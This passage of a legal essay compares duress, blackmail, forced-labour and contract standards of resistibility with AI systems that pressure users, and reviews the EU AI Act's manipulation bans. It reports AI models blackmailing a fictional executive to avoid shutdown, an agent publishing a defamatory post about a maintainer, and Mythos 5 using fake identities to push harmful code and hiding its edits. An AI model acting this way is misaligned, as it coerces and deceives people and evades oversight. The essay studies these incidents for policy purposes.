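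The Commission's 1993 proposal, in report 218, followed the same approach. A timid man could still lose if the jury thought that, even allowing for his timidity, he should have held out. In a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1997), the Home Secretary, Jack Straw, accepted the principle of the proposed reforms to offences of violence, but Parliament never enacted the report's test for duress.

The trial judge's phrase in *Hasan*, "age and background", which the House of Lords quoted, could cover far more than the age and sex that *Bowen* usually allows. Baroness Hale, one of the five judges on the appeal, was concerned about people who find it difficult to leave a violent relationship, and did not think the rule against voluntarily exposing oneself to threats was aimed at battered wives. Her view would allow for a defendant's circumstances without excusing timidity in general.

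Canadian courts have gone further. According to the textbook chapter *Self-Defence, Necessity, and Duress*, Canada's Supreme Court uses a "modified objective standard", which gives the reasonable person the accused's relevant characteristics and experiences. Judges still have to decide which ones are relevant.

The Law Commission later moved in the opposite direction. *A New Homicide Act for England and Wales?* (2005) proposed a stricter test in case Parliament extended duress to murder. Jurors judging firmness would consider the defendant's age, but not his mental age or any psychiatric syndrome. They could consider those two traits only when deciding whether he really feared that someone would carry out the threat. The test would therefore make an allowance for a boy of ten but not for a man of twenty with a mental age of ten, although the two might be equally easy to frighten.

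The Commission's reasons were mostly about how the defences fit together. It wanted jurors to apply the same test to duress and provocation, which a defendant might plead in the same trial. It also pointed out that a mentally ill person accused of murder can plead diminished responsibility, a partial defence that does not exist for lesser crimes. It considered the *Bowen* rule justified for those lesser crimes. These are sensible reasons for a criminal code, but they don't morally justify distinguishing the boy from the man.

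The Law Commission has not yet reached this question in its current review of homicide law. Its consultation on homicide offences, described in *Law of homicide* (2026), ran from 17 June to 30 September 2026 and left defences for a second paper. In its earlier call for evidence, the Commission invited views on duress without proposing a test. It said it would reconsider its 2006 recommendation that duress be a full defence to murder where an ordinary person of reasonable fortitude might have acted as the defendant did. The review also covers people who kill their abusers, so the Commission will have good reason to revisit how the law treats the effects of abuse. But because the review concerns homicide, it may leave the rule for someone in Bowen's position unchanged.

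### Traits an adaptive AI system can exploit

In a duress case, ignoring a defendant's timidity protects the people he harmed, but it doesn't help the person who threatened him. If two men did threaten Bowen, his pliability would be no defence for them, and they may have chosen him because of it. If a regulator used the same list of traits to judge the company behind an AI system, the company would benefit from every weakness left off the list.

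The user in case B is lonely, which is not a recognised psychiatric condition. Under the principles in *Bowen*, his loneliness would count no more than Bowen's suggestibility did. The imagined user would share his age and sex but have ordinary powers of resistance, and would probably log off. If the real user had been diagnosed with depression, the same message might break the rule.

The problem is worse in case C. A robber with a gun relies on a fear that almost everyone shares. An assistant that tries one appeal after another and keeps what works can settle on a weakness that few people share and that is not a recognised medical condition. It might find that a user cannot bear to seem ungrateful, or that she agrees to almost anything late at night. The more precisely the appeal targets her, the less likely it is to work on other people, and the more easily the company could show, under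 a standard modelled on *Bowen*, that a person of ordinary firmness would have resisted.

Lord Taylor's approach in *Emery* would help in some of these cases. Jurors could imagine an ordinary user who had spent the same hundred nights with the companion chatbot and ask whether that user could still leave. This would account for any dependence the chatbot had created, but not for loneliness the user already had when he installed the app.

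The law of provocation offers another possibility. As the Law Commission explained in 2005, jurors could consider a defendant's characteristics when judging how serious a provocation was, while still expecting ordinary self-control for someone of that age and sex. Loneliness can be treated the same way. If the chatbot is a man's only company, its plea puts more pressure on him because he has more to lose by leaving, even if his willpower is ordinary. But suggestibility only makes people easier to influence and does not change what they have to lose, so a user like Bowen would remain unprotected.

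Faked weakness is also less of a worry when a company has kept records. Suppose a chatbot's plea keeps 3 percent of all users online for another hour, but 40 percent of those who have told it that they have no friends. The company then has evidence that people in this group are generally more susceptible, which is what *Bowen* requires of a psychiatric condition. If a diagnosis matters mainly as proof, such records should be able to replace it. They will not always exist, since a system can learn which messages work on someone without recording why.

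With detailed records, a court could divide users into smaller and smaller groups until each contained one person, which would make the objective standard subjective. A drafter could avoid this by leaving the benchmark as it is and adding a rule for weaknesses the company knew about.

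## Tests for the person who applies the pressure

English judges already have a rule for known weaknesses in blackmail cases, where the defendant is the person who made the threat. In a duress case, the defendant is the person who gave in to a threat, so a demanding standard protects different people in the two kinds of case.

If lawmakers expect more courage from people, juries in duress cases will excuse fewer defendants, which helps victims such as burgled householders. Under a rule on AI influence, the same change will lead juries to find that more users should have resisted, so more companies will escape liability for the pressure their products applied.

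This might seem to defeat the analogy, because the best reason for the objective standard was to protect innocent third parties, and a company that designs a chatbot to play on guilt is not one of them.

But an objective standard, based on how ordinary people respond, also lets people know in advance what they may do to strangers. If a charity collector asks a passer-by with severe anxiety for a donation and he empties his bank account, it would be unfair to punish her for an effect she had no reason to expect. This argument no longer applies once she knows about his anxiety and asks him again because of it.

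So the analogy still holds, but it supports a different standard. The ordinary person is a sensible default when the influencer knows nothing about the target, and an influencer who knows more should be held responsible for more. It is also consistent to be strict with both the person who gave in and the person who threatened him. One can think that a man should have refused to commit a burglary and that the gangster should have left him alone.

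### Blackmail

Under section 21 of England's Theft Act 1968, a blackmailer makes an "unwarranted demand with menaces" to gain something or cause someone a loss. A demand is unwarranted unless the person making it believes that he has reasonable grounds for it and that the menaces are a proper way to reinforce it. A creditor who writes "pay me or I'll sue" may frighten even a steady debtor, but he would normally hold both beliefs. The firmness test helps to decide only whether there were menaces. Whether the demand was wrong depends mostly on whether it was unwarranted, and so on what the person making it believed.

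Judges have lowered the threshold for menaces over the past century. In *Anthony Curtis v R* (2024), Jamaica's Court of Appeal quotes a 1914 English case that required the threat to be "calculated to deprive" a person of "ordinarily firm mind" of free and voluntary action. In *R v Clear*, reported in 1968, it was enough that "an ordinary person of normal stability and courage might be influenced" into giving in unwillingly. "Might" sets a much lower threshold than the "would" in the English duress test. The threat can also be fairly mild, since menaces include threats of any action "detrimental" or "unpleasant" to the person addressed.

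The Jamaican case shows how far this test is from the test for duress. Anthony Curtis worked for an electricity company and found that a woman had an illegal connection. He told her that it was "prison work" and that going to court would cost her 50,000 Jamaican dollars, then asked what she could do for him. She gave him 15,000 dollars she had set aside for rent. The judges upheld his conviction for extortion under a statute much like the English one, reasoning that no reasonable person would want to face court or prison. But if she had stolen the money to pay him, the same threat would not have given her a defence of duress in England, because that defence requires a threat of death or serious injury.

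In *R v Garwood* (1987), the jury asked the judge whether a threat amounted to menaces if it frightened a timid victim but might not have frightened other people. E-Law Resources' *R v Garwood*, a summary for law students, reports that the Court of Appeal answered with a known-vulnerability rule: a threat that would not affect a person of normal stability can still be a menace if it did affect the victim and the accused was aware of its likely effect on him.

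Lord Lane gave the ruling in *Garwood*. Six years earlier, in *Graham*, he had required people who plead duress to show the steadfastness of an ordinary citizen. The two decisions are consistent because the timid man in *Graham* had helped to kill someone, while the one in *Garwood* was the victim.

New South Wales legislation has two tests for whether a threat is a menace. According to the Judicial Commission of NSW's *Blackmail*, a set of directions for trial judges, a threat is a menace if it would make a person of "normal stability and courage" act unwillingly. It is also a menace if it would make the particular target act unwillingly and the accused was aware of that person's vulnerability to it. A blackmailer who knew of the vulnerability therefore cannot defend himself by showing that most people would have resisted.

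The accused must also have intended to make a threat and to get the other person to act unwillingly. This requirement protects people who frighten someone by accident, but it is hard to apply to software. An inducement doesn't count as a threat. In a 2020 case, prosecutors first alleged a demand tied to improving the complainant's job prospects, and they had to change the charge to allege that her prospects would suffer if she refused. Many of the appeals an AI system makes to its users, such as flattery or a discount that ends at midnight, would count as inducements rather than threats.

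### Forced labour and contracts

American forced-labour law accounts for the target's weakness differently. Section 1589 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to knowingly obtain someone's labour by certain means, including threats of serious harm. The harm may be psychological, financial or reputational. It is serious if it would "compel a reasonable person of the same background and in the same circumstances" to work in order to avoid it.

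An employer might threaten a live-in cleaner that if she leaves, he will tell her family abroad that she has been selling sex. She would lose her family, whereas a cleaner whose relatives would ignore the message could leave. The phrase "same background" lets jurors consider what the threat means to a woman in her position without asking whether she is braver or more timid than other people. In *Garwood*, the victim's timidity counted only because the accused knew its likely effect. Section 1589 makes the cleaner's background part of the benchmark, and the definition of serious harm does not mention what the employer knew about her background, although he must have acted knowingly.

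The section is therefore a promising model for loneliness in case B. It is less useful for a user whose only unusual trait is giving in easily, because "reasonable" still excludes that trait.

Contract law goes further towards a subjective standard, perhaps because judges there decide whether a bargain is binding and don't have to punish anyone. In *Barton v Armstrong*, Armstrong, an Australian businessman, threatened to have Barton killed, and Barton signed a deed that favoured Armstrong. The trial judge thought Barton had signed mainly for business reasons. The Privy Council, then the final court for such appeals, held in 1973 that the deed did not bind Barton if the threats were even one of his reasons for signing, regardless of what a firmer man would have done. Armstrong had to prove that the threats had contributed nothing.

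Judges are more cautious about economic threats, such as a supplier's threat to stop deliveries unless the customer pays more. They consider whether the customer had a practical alternative, such as another supplier or a quick lawsuit. The test in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981) is similarly whether an improper threat left the victim "no reasonable alternative". Under its commentary, a person who makes such a threat can't use the victim's timidity as an excuse. The institute's Model Penal Code makes no similar allowance for timid defendants.

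Undue influence doesn't require a threat. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman joined a religious sisterhood, took vows of poverty and obedience, and gave her property to its superior. The order's rules forbade her to seek outside advice without permission. The Court of Appeal thought she could have recovered what remained of the property if she had not waited years after leaving to ask for it. The judges did not need to find that the superior had behaved badly. When someone makes a large gift to a person they trust and depend on, and ordinary motives don't easily explain it, judges can require the recipient to show that the giver acted freely.

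Duress in contract law requires improper pressure, while undue influence requires dependence that someone has abused or is presumed to have abused. Undue influence fits a companion chatbot better. If the lonely user had spent his savings on virtual gifts after a hundred nights of conversation, a judge applying this doctrine by analogy could ask the company to show that he had chosen freely. But the doctrine only lets courts undo transactions, and cancelling a contract with the chatbot's maker would not give the user in case B his job back.

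### When the threat fails

If we judge an influence by its results, we have no grounds to condemn it when the target refuses. English blackmail law avoids this problem. According to E-Law Resources, a threat that might have affected an ordinary person was sufficient in *Clear*, even though the person threatened was unmoved.

The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Lambert, R. v* (2009) is a good illustration. Lewis Lambert telephoned the grandmother of a man who owed him money and pretended to be her grandson. Apparently crying, he said that people had tied him up and wanted £5,000. She was frightened, but the judges described her as "of a robust disposition". She told him he had a cheek to ask and that she didn't have £5. When he rang again, she told him to try his mother. The family called the police, and a jury convicted Lambert of blackmail although he had received no money.

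On appeal, his barrister argued that a man who poses as the victim threatens nobody. The judges saw no difference between pretending to be the victim and pretending to be the aggressor, since either way the caller pressured the grandmother by making her fear for someone she loved. They added that a gentle request can be more sinister than a rude one.

This has some bearing on case B, where the chatbot says that it will suffer if the user leaves. The resemblance is imperfect, because the suffering would come from the user's departure rather than from invented kidnappers, and the demand is for company rather than cash. If the chatbot instead said that its makers would delete it tonight unless the user bought a subscription, the message would come very close to Lambert's telephone calls.

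The known-vulnerability rule works less well when the threat fails. In *Garwood* the threat had affected the timid victim. Suppose a blackmailer learns that a woman is terrified of her former husband and threatens to send him her address. She has strong reason to give in but just manages to refuse. If the threat would also have moved an ordinary person, her refusal doesn't matter. If it would not, the prosecution must rely on the known-vulnerability rule, and her refusal is evidence that the threat would not have made even her act unwillingly. A drafter could close this gap by basing the test on the effect the threatener expected instead of the effect the threat had. The rule would then resemble Rudinow's account of manipulation, in which the manipulator targets a weakness he believes the other person has.

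The other two bodies of law depend more on whether the pressure succeeds. An employer whose threats fail to keep a worker has not obtained her labour under section 1589, although prosecutors can charge an attempt. In contract law, a judge has no contract to set aside if the threat failed to produce one.

There is a practical reason to follow the blackmail cases for AI systems. A human blackmailer who fails may give up or go to prison, but a company can send the same message to the next user for almost no money, so the first refusal is little evidence of how many people will eventually give in.

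### AI systems that put pressure on people

In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic tested how models would behave inside a simulated company. Some models learned from emails that a fictional executive was having an affair, and threatened to reveal it to avoid being shut down. Shambaugh recalls in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that Anthropic considered such scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely. An English court accepted in 1895 that a threat to expose adultery could be a menace, so a jury could easily find that this one was too. The executive didn't exist, so there is nobody to examine under a subjective standard, but an objective standard can still be applied to the message. That is an advantage for anyone testing a system before releasing it.

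Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, he closed a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human who understands each contribution. The agent then searched for information about him and published a post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and included invented details, but he did not change his mind.

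Anthropic (2026) describes the post as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision. That is debatable under the plain definition of coercion, because the agent attacked him without first threatening to do so unless he accepted its code. Any threat lay in the prospect of more posts. English judges do accept implied threats as menaces, but the gain or loss in blackmail must be in money or other property, and getting code accepted into a free library hardly qualifies.

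Shambaugh called the attack ineffectual but thought it would work today "against the right person". His worry concerns the difference between an objective and a subjective standard. A maintainer who isn't easily hurt by criticism and has supportive colleagues can ignore such a post, but one who is looking for work, or has a secret the agent might find, may not be able to.

The most serious of these incidents happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. In July 2026, AISI asked models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI explains in its *Incident Report* that the testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic says in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that its model Mythos 5 took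 unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst run, the model tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

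A person of normal stability and courage is the wrong benchmark here. The fake accounts gave the maintainer false evidence about how many people wanted the change, so he needed suspicion, not courage. A timid maintainer who checked the accounts might have refused code that a brave but trusting one might have approved. If drafters want a resistibility standard to cover deception, they have to ask whether a reasonable person could have detected it. Even then, a maintainer who believes several apparently independent colleagues is not unreasonable, and AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

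### What a system or its developer knows

A known-vulnerability rule applies only if whoever exerted the pressure knew about the other person's vulnerability. Jurors infer what a human blackmailer knew from what he said and did. For an AI system, the evidence can include the information it held, the reasoning it wrote down while it acted, and its answers to later questions, and these may conflict.

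*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a disagreement of this kind. The researchers, from AISI, reconstructed the moment just before the model submitted the harmful code. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added statements to that summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model carry on in a simulation or asked it about the maintainer.

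After about four such additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But it still attacked in every sample, even after sixteen additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples. Six of the seven models they tested showed a similar gap between answers and behaviour, although for some the gap depended on the wording of the question.

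The reasoning the models wrote down while acting was not a reliable guide either. Only 11 to 57 percent of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit thought about harm to real people. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments that he was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that he was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers identified, from any model, pointed towards a simulated maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning and suspect that training models to complete tasks contributes to it, though they say their evidence for the cause is indirect.

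These experiments tested whether the model recognised that a person was real, not whether it recognised that a person was weak. Still, they are a reason to be wary of excusing an AI system, or its maker, because the system's written reasoning showed no awareness of a weakness. A rule that accepted honest but unreasonable beliefs would reward a system for talking itself into them. It would be safer to ask what the available information supported, as English judges do when a defendant pleading duress was mistaken about a threat.

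The wording of the rule matters too. New South Wales requires the accused to be aware of the target's vulnerability, while the English case *Garwood* required him to be aware of the likely effect of his actions. The sales assistant in case C may have nothing like a description of the borrower's weakness, only a prediction that this appeal has a 40 percent chance of working on her and a 2 percent chance of working on anyone else. The English wording would cover the assistant more easily, because that prediction is about a likely effect.

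What the humans knew is harder to establish. In the matplotlib case, the agent's anonymous operator said that he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before publication, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. His own word is the main evidence for this. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* reports that the agent switched between models from several providers, and quotes Shambaugh as saying that "No one company had the full picture" of what it was doing. If a standard requires a human to have been aware, everyone involved could escape it, because the agent had gathered the information about Shambaugh and no person had read it.

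A legislature could treat information that a system gathers and uses as known to whoever deployed it, much as courts often attribute an employee's knowledge to a company. This may seem objectionable because operators of small hobby projects would have to answer for things they could not realistically have read. But those operators chose to let the system act without supervision, a choice the person it targeted did not make.

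Companies might respond by collecting less information about their users, which is a good result if it prevents targeting. But if a company keeps using a message it has reason to think is harmful and merely avoids finding out whom it harms, the forced-labour statute is a better model than *Garwood*. The statute punishes people who knowingly profit from a venture that uses forced labour if they knew about the forced labour or acted "in reckless disregard" of it.

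A recklessness test would also help with the companion app whose plea traps one user in ten thousand. The company may know it has about a thousand such users without being able to name one. That statistical knowledge alone can't be enough to condemn it, because any charity that writes to ten million people can also expect a few to give more than they can afford. The case against the company is much stronger if it knew from its own tests that the plea was the cause, a plain "goodbye" would have done no harm, and it kept the plea because it increased the time people spent on the app.

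## What current AI rules ask about resistance

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, among other practices. These two bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Neither ban contains the word "resist", but the idea appears in the Act's preamble and in official guidance. The guidance also borrows the hypothetical "average consumer" from consumer law.

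### The ban on manipulation

The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), into four conditions, all of which a regulator must establish. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

1. Someone must place an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. This covers the developer of a companion chatbot and any business that deploys it. The Act largely leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the anonymous operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh might escape if he was only a hobbyist.

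2. The system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The Commission's examples include images that flash past too quickly to notice and a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam.

3. The technique must have the aim or the effect of "materially distorting" people's behaviour. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.

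4. The distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm may be physical, psychological or financial, and it may fall on somebody else.

The Commission reads "purposefully" more broadly than the word seems to allow, so the ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. A system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from the approval of people who rate its answers. The ban does not apply if the manipulation is incidental and the developer took suitable precautions.

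Resistance appears in the preamble, which judges use to interpret the articles. According to the text reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 29*, the ban covers techniques that people do not consciously notice, and techniques they do notice if they "can still be deceived or are not able to control or resist them". Without those words, a company could defend an openly manipulative message by pointing out that the user saw what it was doing. Inability to resist therefore widens the ban. Under the recital, a hidden or deceptive technique can qualify without any inquiry into whether the target could resist it, whereas a resistibility standard would require inability to resist in every case.

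The threshold is also lower than the recital's wording suggests. The European Commission takes "appreciable impairment" to mean a substantially reduced ability to make informed and autonomous decisions. The rule might therefore cover a user who could have logged off with great effort, even though he was not what the Model Penal Code calls "unable to resist".

The word "informed" is a harder problem. The lonely user in case B knows that it is three in the morning and that he will lose his job if he keeps this up, but he still can't leave. The software maintainer in case A is also informed, since a person who receives a blackmail threat usually understands his options very well. The Commission addresses this by adding "autonomous" to "informed", and by saying that material distortion can involve a degree of coercion. That reading is sensible and fits the recital, but a company facing a fine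 of 7 percent of its turnover would argue that the article itself mentions only informed decisions.

### The average member of the targeted group

In paragraphs 76 to 84 of the guidelines, the Commission draws on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's 2005 general law against unfair selling, to decide whose behaviour to consider when assessing whether a technique distorts behaviour. Under that directive, a regulator need only show that a sales practice was likely to change an average consumer's decision, not that it actually changed anyone's.

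The Commission recommends the same approach for AI, to stay consistent with the directive, which the Act is meant to complement. When a system affects a group, regulators should consider whether the technique is likely to appreciably impair the decision-making of an "average" individual within the targeted group.

The outcome depends on how a regulator defines the group. If the companion app sends its plea to all ten million users, the average user logs off, and the company has probably not distorted anyone's behaviour in the relevant sense. If the app sends the plea only to people who have told it that they have no friends, the average member of the group is lonely and may well stay, so targeting weakens the company's position. Under a standard modelled on *Bowen*, the English case about which traits count in duress, targeting would help the company, because the imagined person would keep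 ordinary powers of resistance however carefully the company had chosen its targets.

The sales assistant in case C tailors its appeals to a single borrower, so there is no wider group from which to take an average person. The Commission says that if the average individual's perspective "proves difficult or ineffective to assess", for example because the manipulation is highly personalised, regulators may examine the case from the perspective of specific individuals. It bases this on the wording of the Act, which refers to the behaviour of "a person" as well as a group.

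For personalised messages, the guidelines switch from an objective standard to a subjective one. They don't explain how personalised a message has to be before the average-person test stops applying, or who has to prove that it is. One of the Commission's own examples seems not to use that test at all. A well-being chatbot exploits individual weaknesses and encourages users to exercise without rest or water, and some of them have heart attacks. The Commission considers this banned if the provider could reasonably expect "certain users" to follow the advice and took no suitable precautions, even though most users would presumably not follow it.

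The fallback does not require the company to have known about the individual's weakness, as the English blackmail case *Garwood* did, but foreseeability limits the company's responsibility in a similar way. The Commission would not blame a provider for harm that the provider could neither foresee nor control, such as a user's depression after events elsewhere in his life. For a company with detailed records of its users, this is probably stricter than a knowledge test, because the company cannot avoid responsibility by leaving the records unread.

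### Compass Banca and the biased consumer

The Court of Justice has long used the borrowed benchmark of the average consumer, whom it defines as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". An Italian court recently asked whether this definition assumes more rationality than real consumers have.

The case concerned Compass Banca, a bank that offered borrowers optional insurance, covering risks unrelated to the loan, at the moment they signed for the loan. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) recount in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* that the Italian competition authority thought presenting the two contracts together made customers see them as inseparable. Psychologists call this a framing effect, in which the way a choice is presented changes what people choose. The authority wanted a seven-day gap between the two signatures. The bank refused, and in 2019 the authority fined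 it €4.7 million for an aggressive commercial practice. The authority stressed that people who ask for loans are often in need and in a hurry.

On appeal, Italy's Council of State asked the Court of Justice whether the legal standard of the average consumer should still resemble *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory. Advocate General Emiliou, the court's adviser on the case, answered that the standard had never assumed perfect rationality. If consumers always acted rationally, they would not need protection from practices that distort their behaviour.

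In November 2024, the court kept the definition but accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. A regulator still cannot win just by showing that a practice might trigger a bias. It must be "duly established" that, in the particular circumstances, the practice affects the average consumer enough to distort his behaviour materially. IPPT's legal database entry *CJEU* (2025) adds that, according to the court, offering a loan and unrelated insurance together is not always an aggressive practice, even if it is likely to create a framing bias. But once a regulator has established that a particular trader's practice is unfair, it may impose a cooling-off period.

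This is a modest gain for consumers who use AI. A company can't defend a false countdown or a guilt-inducing goodbye by arguing that a sensible adult has no biases. But it can still demand proof of how the message affected ordinary people, and the general test still doesn't cover consumers who are "very credulous or naïve".

Under the average-person test, judges decide for themselves how the average consumer would typically react, with help from behavioural research. The European Commission explains that a regulator need not prove that a given percentage of consumers gave in. The benchmark is supposed to balance consumer protection against free trade. This is close to the normative reading of "reasonable" in duress, under which the behaviour of most people is evidence but not decisive.

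Hinrichs and De Hert think the court set a rather high standard of proof, and they expect national courts to disagree about when a bias has been "duly established". They also point to scholars who want the law to treat vulnerability as a condition everyone shares, particularly online, where companies can detect or create weaknesses. The court did not take up that suggestion.

The average chatbot user is also hard to define because some people confide in chatbots and others use them as search engines. A post on the blog EU Law Analysis (2025) considers the argument that advertising inside a general-purpose chatbot is manipulative by design because it exploits the trust of users who confide in it. The post objects that this argument ignores people who use the chatbot as a search engine. Since an average of the two groups describes neither, a regulator would do better to treat confiding users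 as a separate group, at least where the company's systems can identify them.

The 2005 directive has two further rules that soften the benchmark. The first applies when a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group that is vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If the trader could reasonably foresee this, judges use the average member of that group as the benchmark. English judges refused to consider traits like credulity in *Bowen*. The second rule, in Article 9, has judges assessing an aggressive practice consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. This known-vulnerability rule would fit an AI sales assistant that approached a user because he had mentioned his wife's death.

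### The ban on exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if the aim or effect is to materially distort their behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. According to the European Commission, people in these groups are generally less able to "recognise or resist" manipulative practices.

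Because the law presumes this, a regulator has less to prove. It does not have to show that the system appreciably impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, as it must under Article 5(1)(a), or that the system used a hidden or deceptive technique. The Commission's examples include a toy that praises children for attempting increasingly risky stunts, and an algorithm that targets people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory loans.

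The list overlaps with the one in *Bowen* but is broader in some respects. Disability under the Act includes long-term intellectual impairments, so Cecil Bowen might well qualify. Poverty also counts, and temporary conditions such as unemployment or heavy debt may count. If the borrower in case C was already deep in debt, this ban might protect her even if no other rule did.

Article 5(1)(b) does not protect the lonely user in case B. The Commission excludes loneliness because anyone can experience it and it is not specific to a social or economic situation, though it adds that Article 5(1)(a) may still cover systems that exploit loneliness. The exclusion is more defensible than it looks, because a presumption that saves the regulator from proving impairment has to attach to something fairly stable and easy to verify. Otherwise, every company could face it over every user. But the lonely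 user then has to rely on Article 5(1)(a), which requires more proof, even though his loneliness may weaken him more than old age weakens a healthy woman of seventy.

Part of this ban depends on what a company knows. A system that disadvantages poor people because of biased training data does not automatically exploit them. The Commission considers it exploitation if the provider or the business using the system knows that it unlawfully discriminates against poor people, knows that significant harm is reasonably likely, and fails to correct the problem. A company that notices the pattern in its own data therefore can't defend itself by saying it never meant to target anyone. The rule may be harder to enforce than it sounds. *Civil Law Remedies as Tools for Regulatory Guidance and Enforcement* (Bello y Villarino, 2025) uses online betting advertisements to examine the ambiguities and explores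 how private lawsuits could supplement regulators' work.

### Whether the bans assume rational users

The best-developed criticism of the bans, Tegan Cohen's *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), concerns an early draft, the Commission's 2021 proposal. It argues that the proposal divided people into a few vulnerable groups and everybody else, and assumed that everybody else had the resources to withstand covert and systematic influence. Cohen objects that machine learning is dangerous because it can find weaknesses particular to one person, perhaps even to that person on one evening. An objective standard excludes such weaknesses by design. In 2017, a leaked Facebook sales document described how the company could infer when young users felt stressed or insecure, though Facebook denied targeting people on that basis. A list of vulnerable groups cannot capture such temporary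 states, because a healthy adult or teenager can feel insecure one day and fine two days later.

Part of her argument is that the faintest sound a person can hear varies with tiredness, age and attention, so a rule based on what the "average" person can notice protects people with weaker senses less. The same reasoning applies to willpower. She would start by assuming that every target is potentially vulnerable, and would not expect people to protect themselves from manipulation by reading disclosures and staying constantly alert.

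She also concedes that a purely subjective standard could make a company liable for a user's lapse of attention that its system did nothing to cause. If a man misses an important line on a screen because his baby is crying, it would be odd to say that the website manipulated him.

The final Act addresses some of these criticisms. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques to a draft that had covered only subliminal ones. It also added social and economic situations to the list of vulnerabilities, included financial harm, and extended the ban to systems that distort behaviour without anyone intending it. The Commission's fallback of considering specific individuals addresses much of Tegan Cohen's complaint about objective standards, but this fallback appears only in non-binding guidance. The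 Forum still considers the threshold high and some of its elements very subjective.

More recent critics think the problem remains. Boine (2025) argues in a doctoral thesis, *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions*, that flawed beliefs about human rationality and free will have left the EU with a ban that misses a wide range of manipulative practices. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, worries that a chatbot may reinforce a user's despair over weeks or months in conversations that each look insignificant. The recital does count harms that accumulate over time, but Krook doubts that regulators could prove that a chatbot manipulated someone "purposefully", or that it caused the harm when the person was already ill. The guidelines make purpose easier to prove by counting techniques that a system learned on its own, but they do little to make causation easier to prove.

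*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) objects instead that a chatbot's accurate answers can still mislead, and that the ban will miss most such cases because it requires significant harm. Consumer law partly addresses the first point, since the Court of Justice has held that accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way. The second point is right. In the Commission's view, the number of people harmed helps to show that harm is significant, but the effect on each individual must be material too. If a plea makes ten million users lose an hour of sleep each, the ban probably doesn't apply.

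That may be acceptable for a ban of this kind. The Commission says regulators should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines and interfere most with other people's freedom. Milder manipulation falls under other laws. The consumer directive does not require significant harm, the EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, and data protection law requires companies to process personal data fairly.

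The claim that the Act assumes rational users is too strong. According to the recital, people can recognise a manipulative technique and still give in to it, and *Compass Banca* allows regulators to take account of ordinary biases. The complaint about proof is better founded. In Case B, a regulator would have to show that the plea, rather than his loneliness, kept the man online, and the company holds most of the evidence.

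### Avoidable injuries in American law

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5. The main general tool is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under section 45(n) of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, the FTC may treat a practice as unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that is "not reasonably avoidable by consumers themselves" and not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

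Of the rules considered here, the FTC's unfairness rule most resembles a resistibility standard, because an injury that consumers could reasonably have avoided cannot make a practice unfair. But avoiding is not quite the same as resisting. In *Orkin Exterminating Co. v. FTC* (1988), a pest-control company had promised more than 200,000 customers a fixed annual fee and then raised it. A federal appeals court approved the approach of the FTC, which had considered whether customers had reason to anticipate the harm and the means to avoid it, but not how brave or strong-willed they were. Nothing in their contracts had warned them of an increase.

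In its *Policy Statement on Unfairness* (1980), the FTC said that it acts when a seller unreasonably creates or takes advantage of an obstacle to free decisions, and that it does not second-guess people's choices. Its examples included a repairman who takes apart a household appliance for inspection and refuses to reassemble it until the owner signs a service contract, and sellers who promote fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients. The FTC treated both as grounds for action, although the repairman's pressure would work on anyone and the sellers target people who are unusually susceptible.

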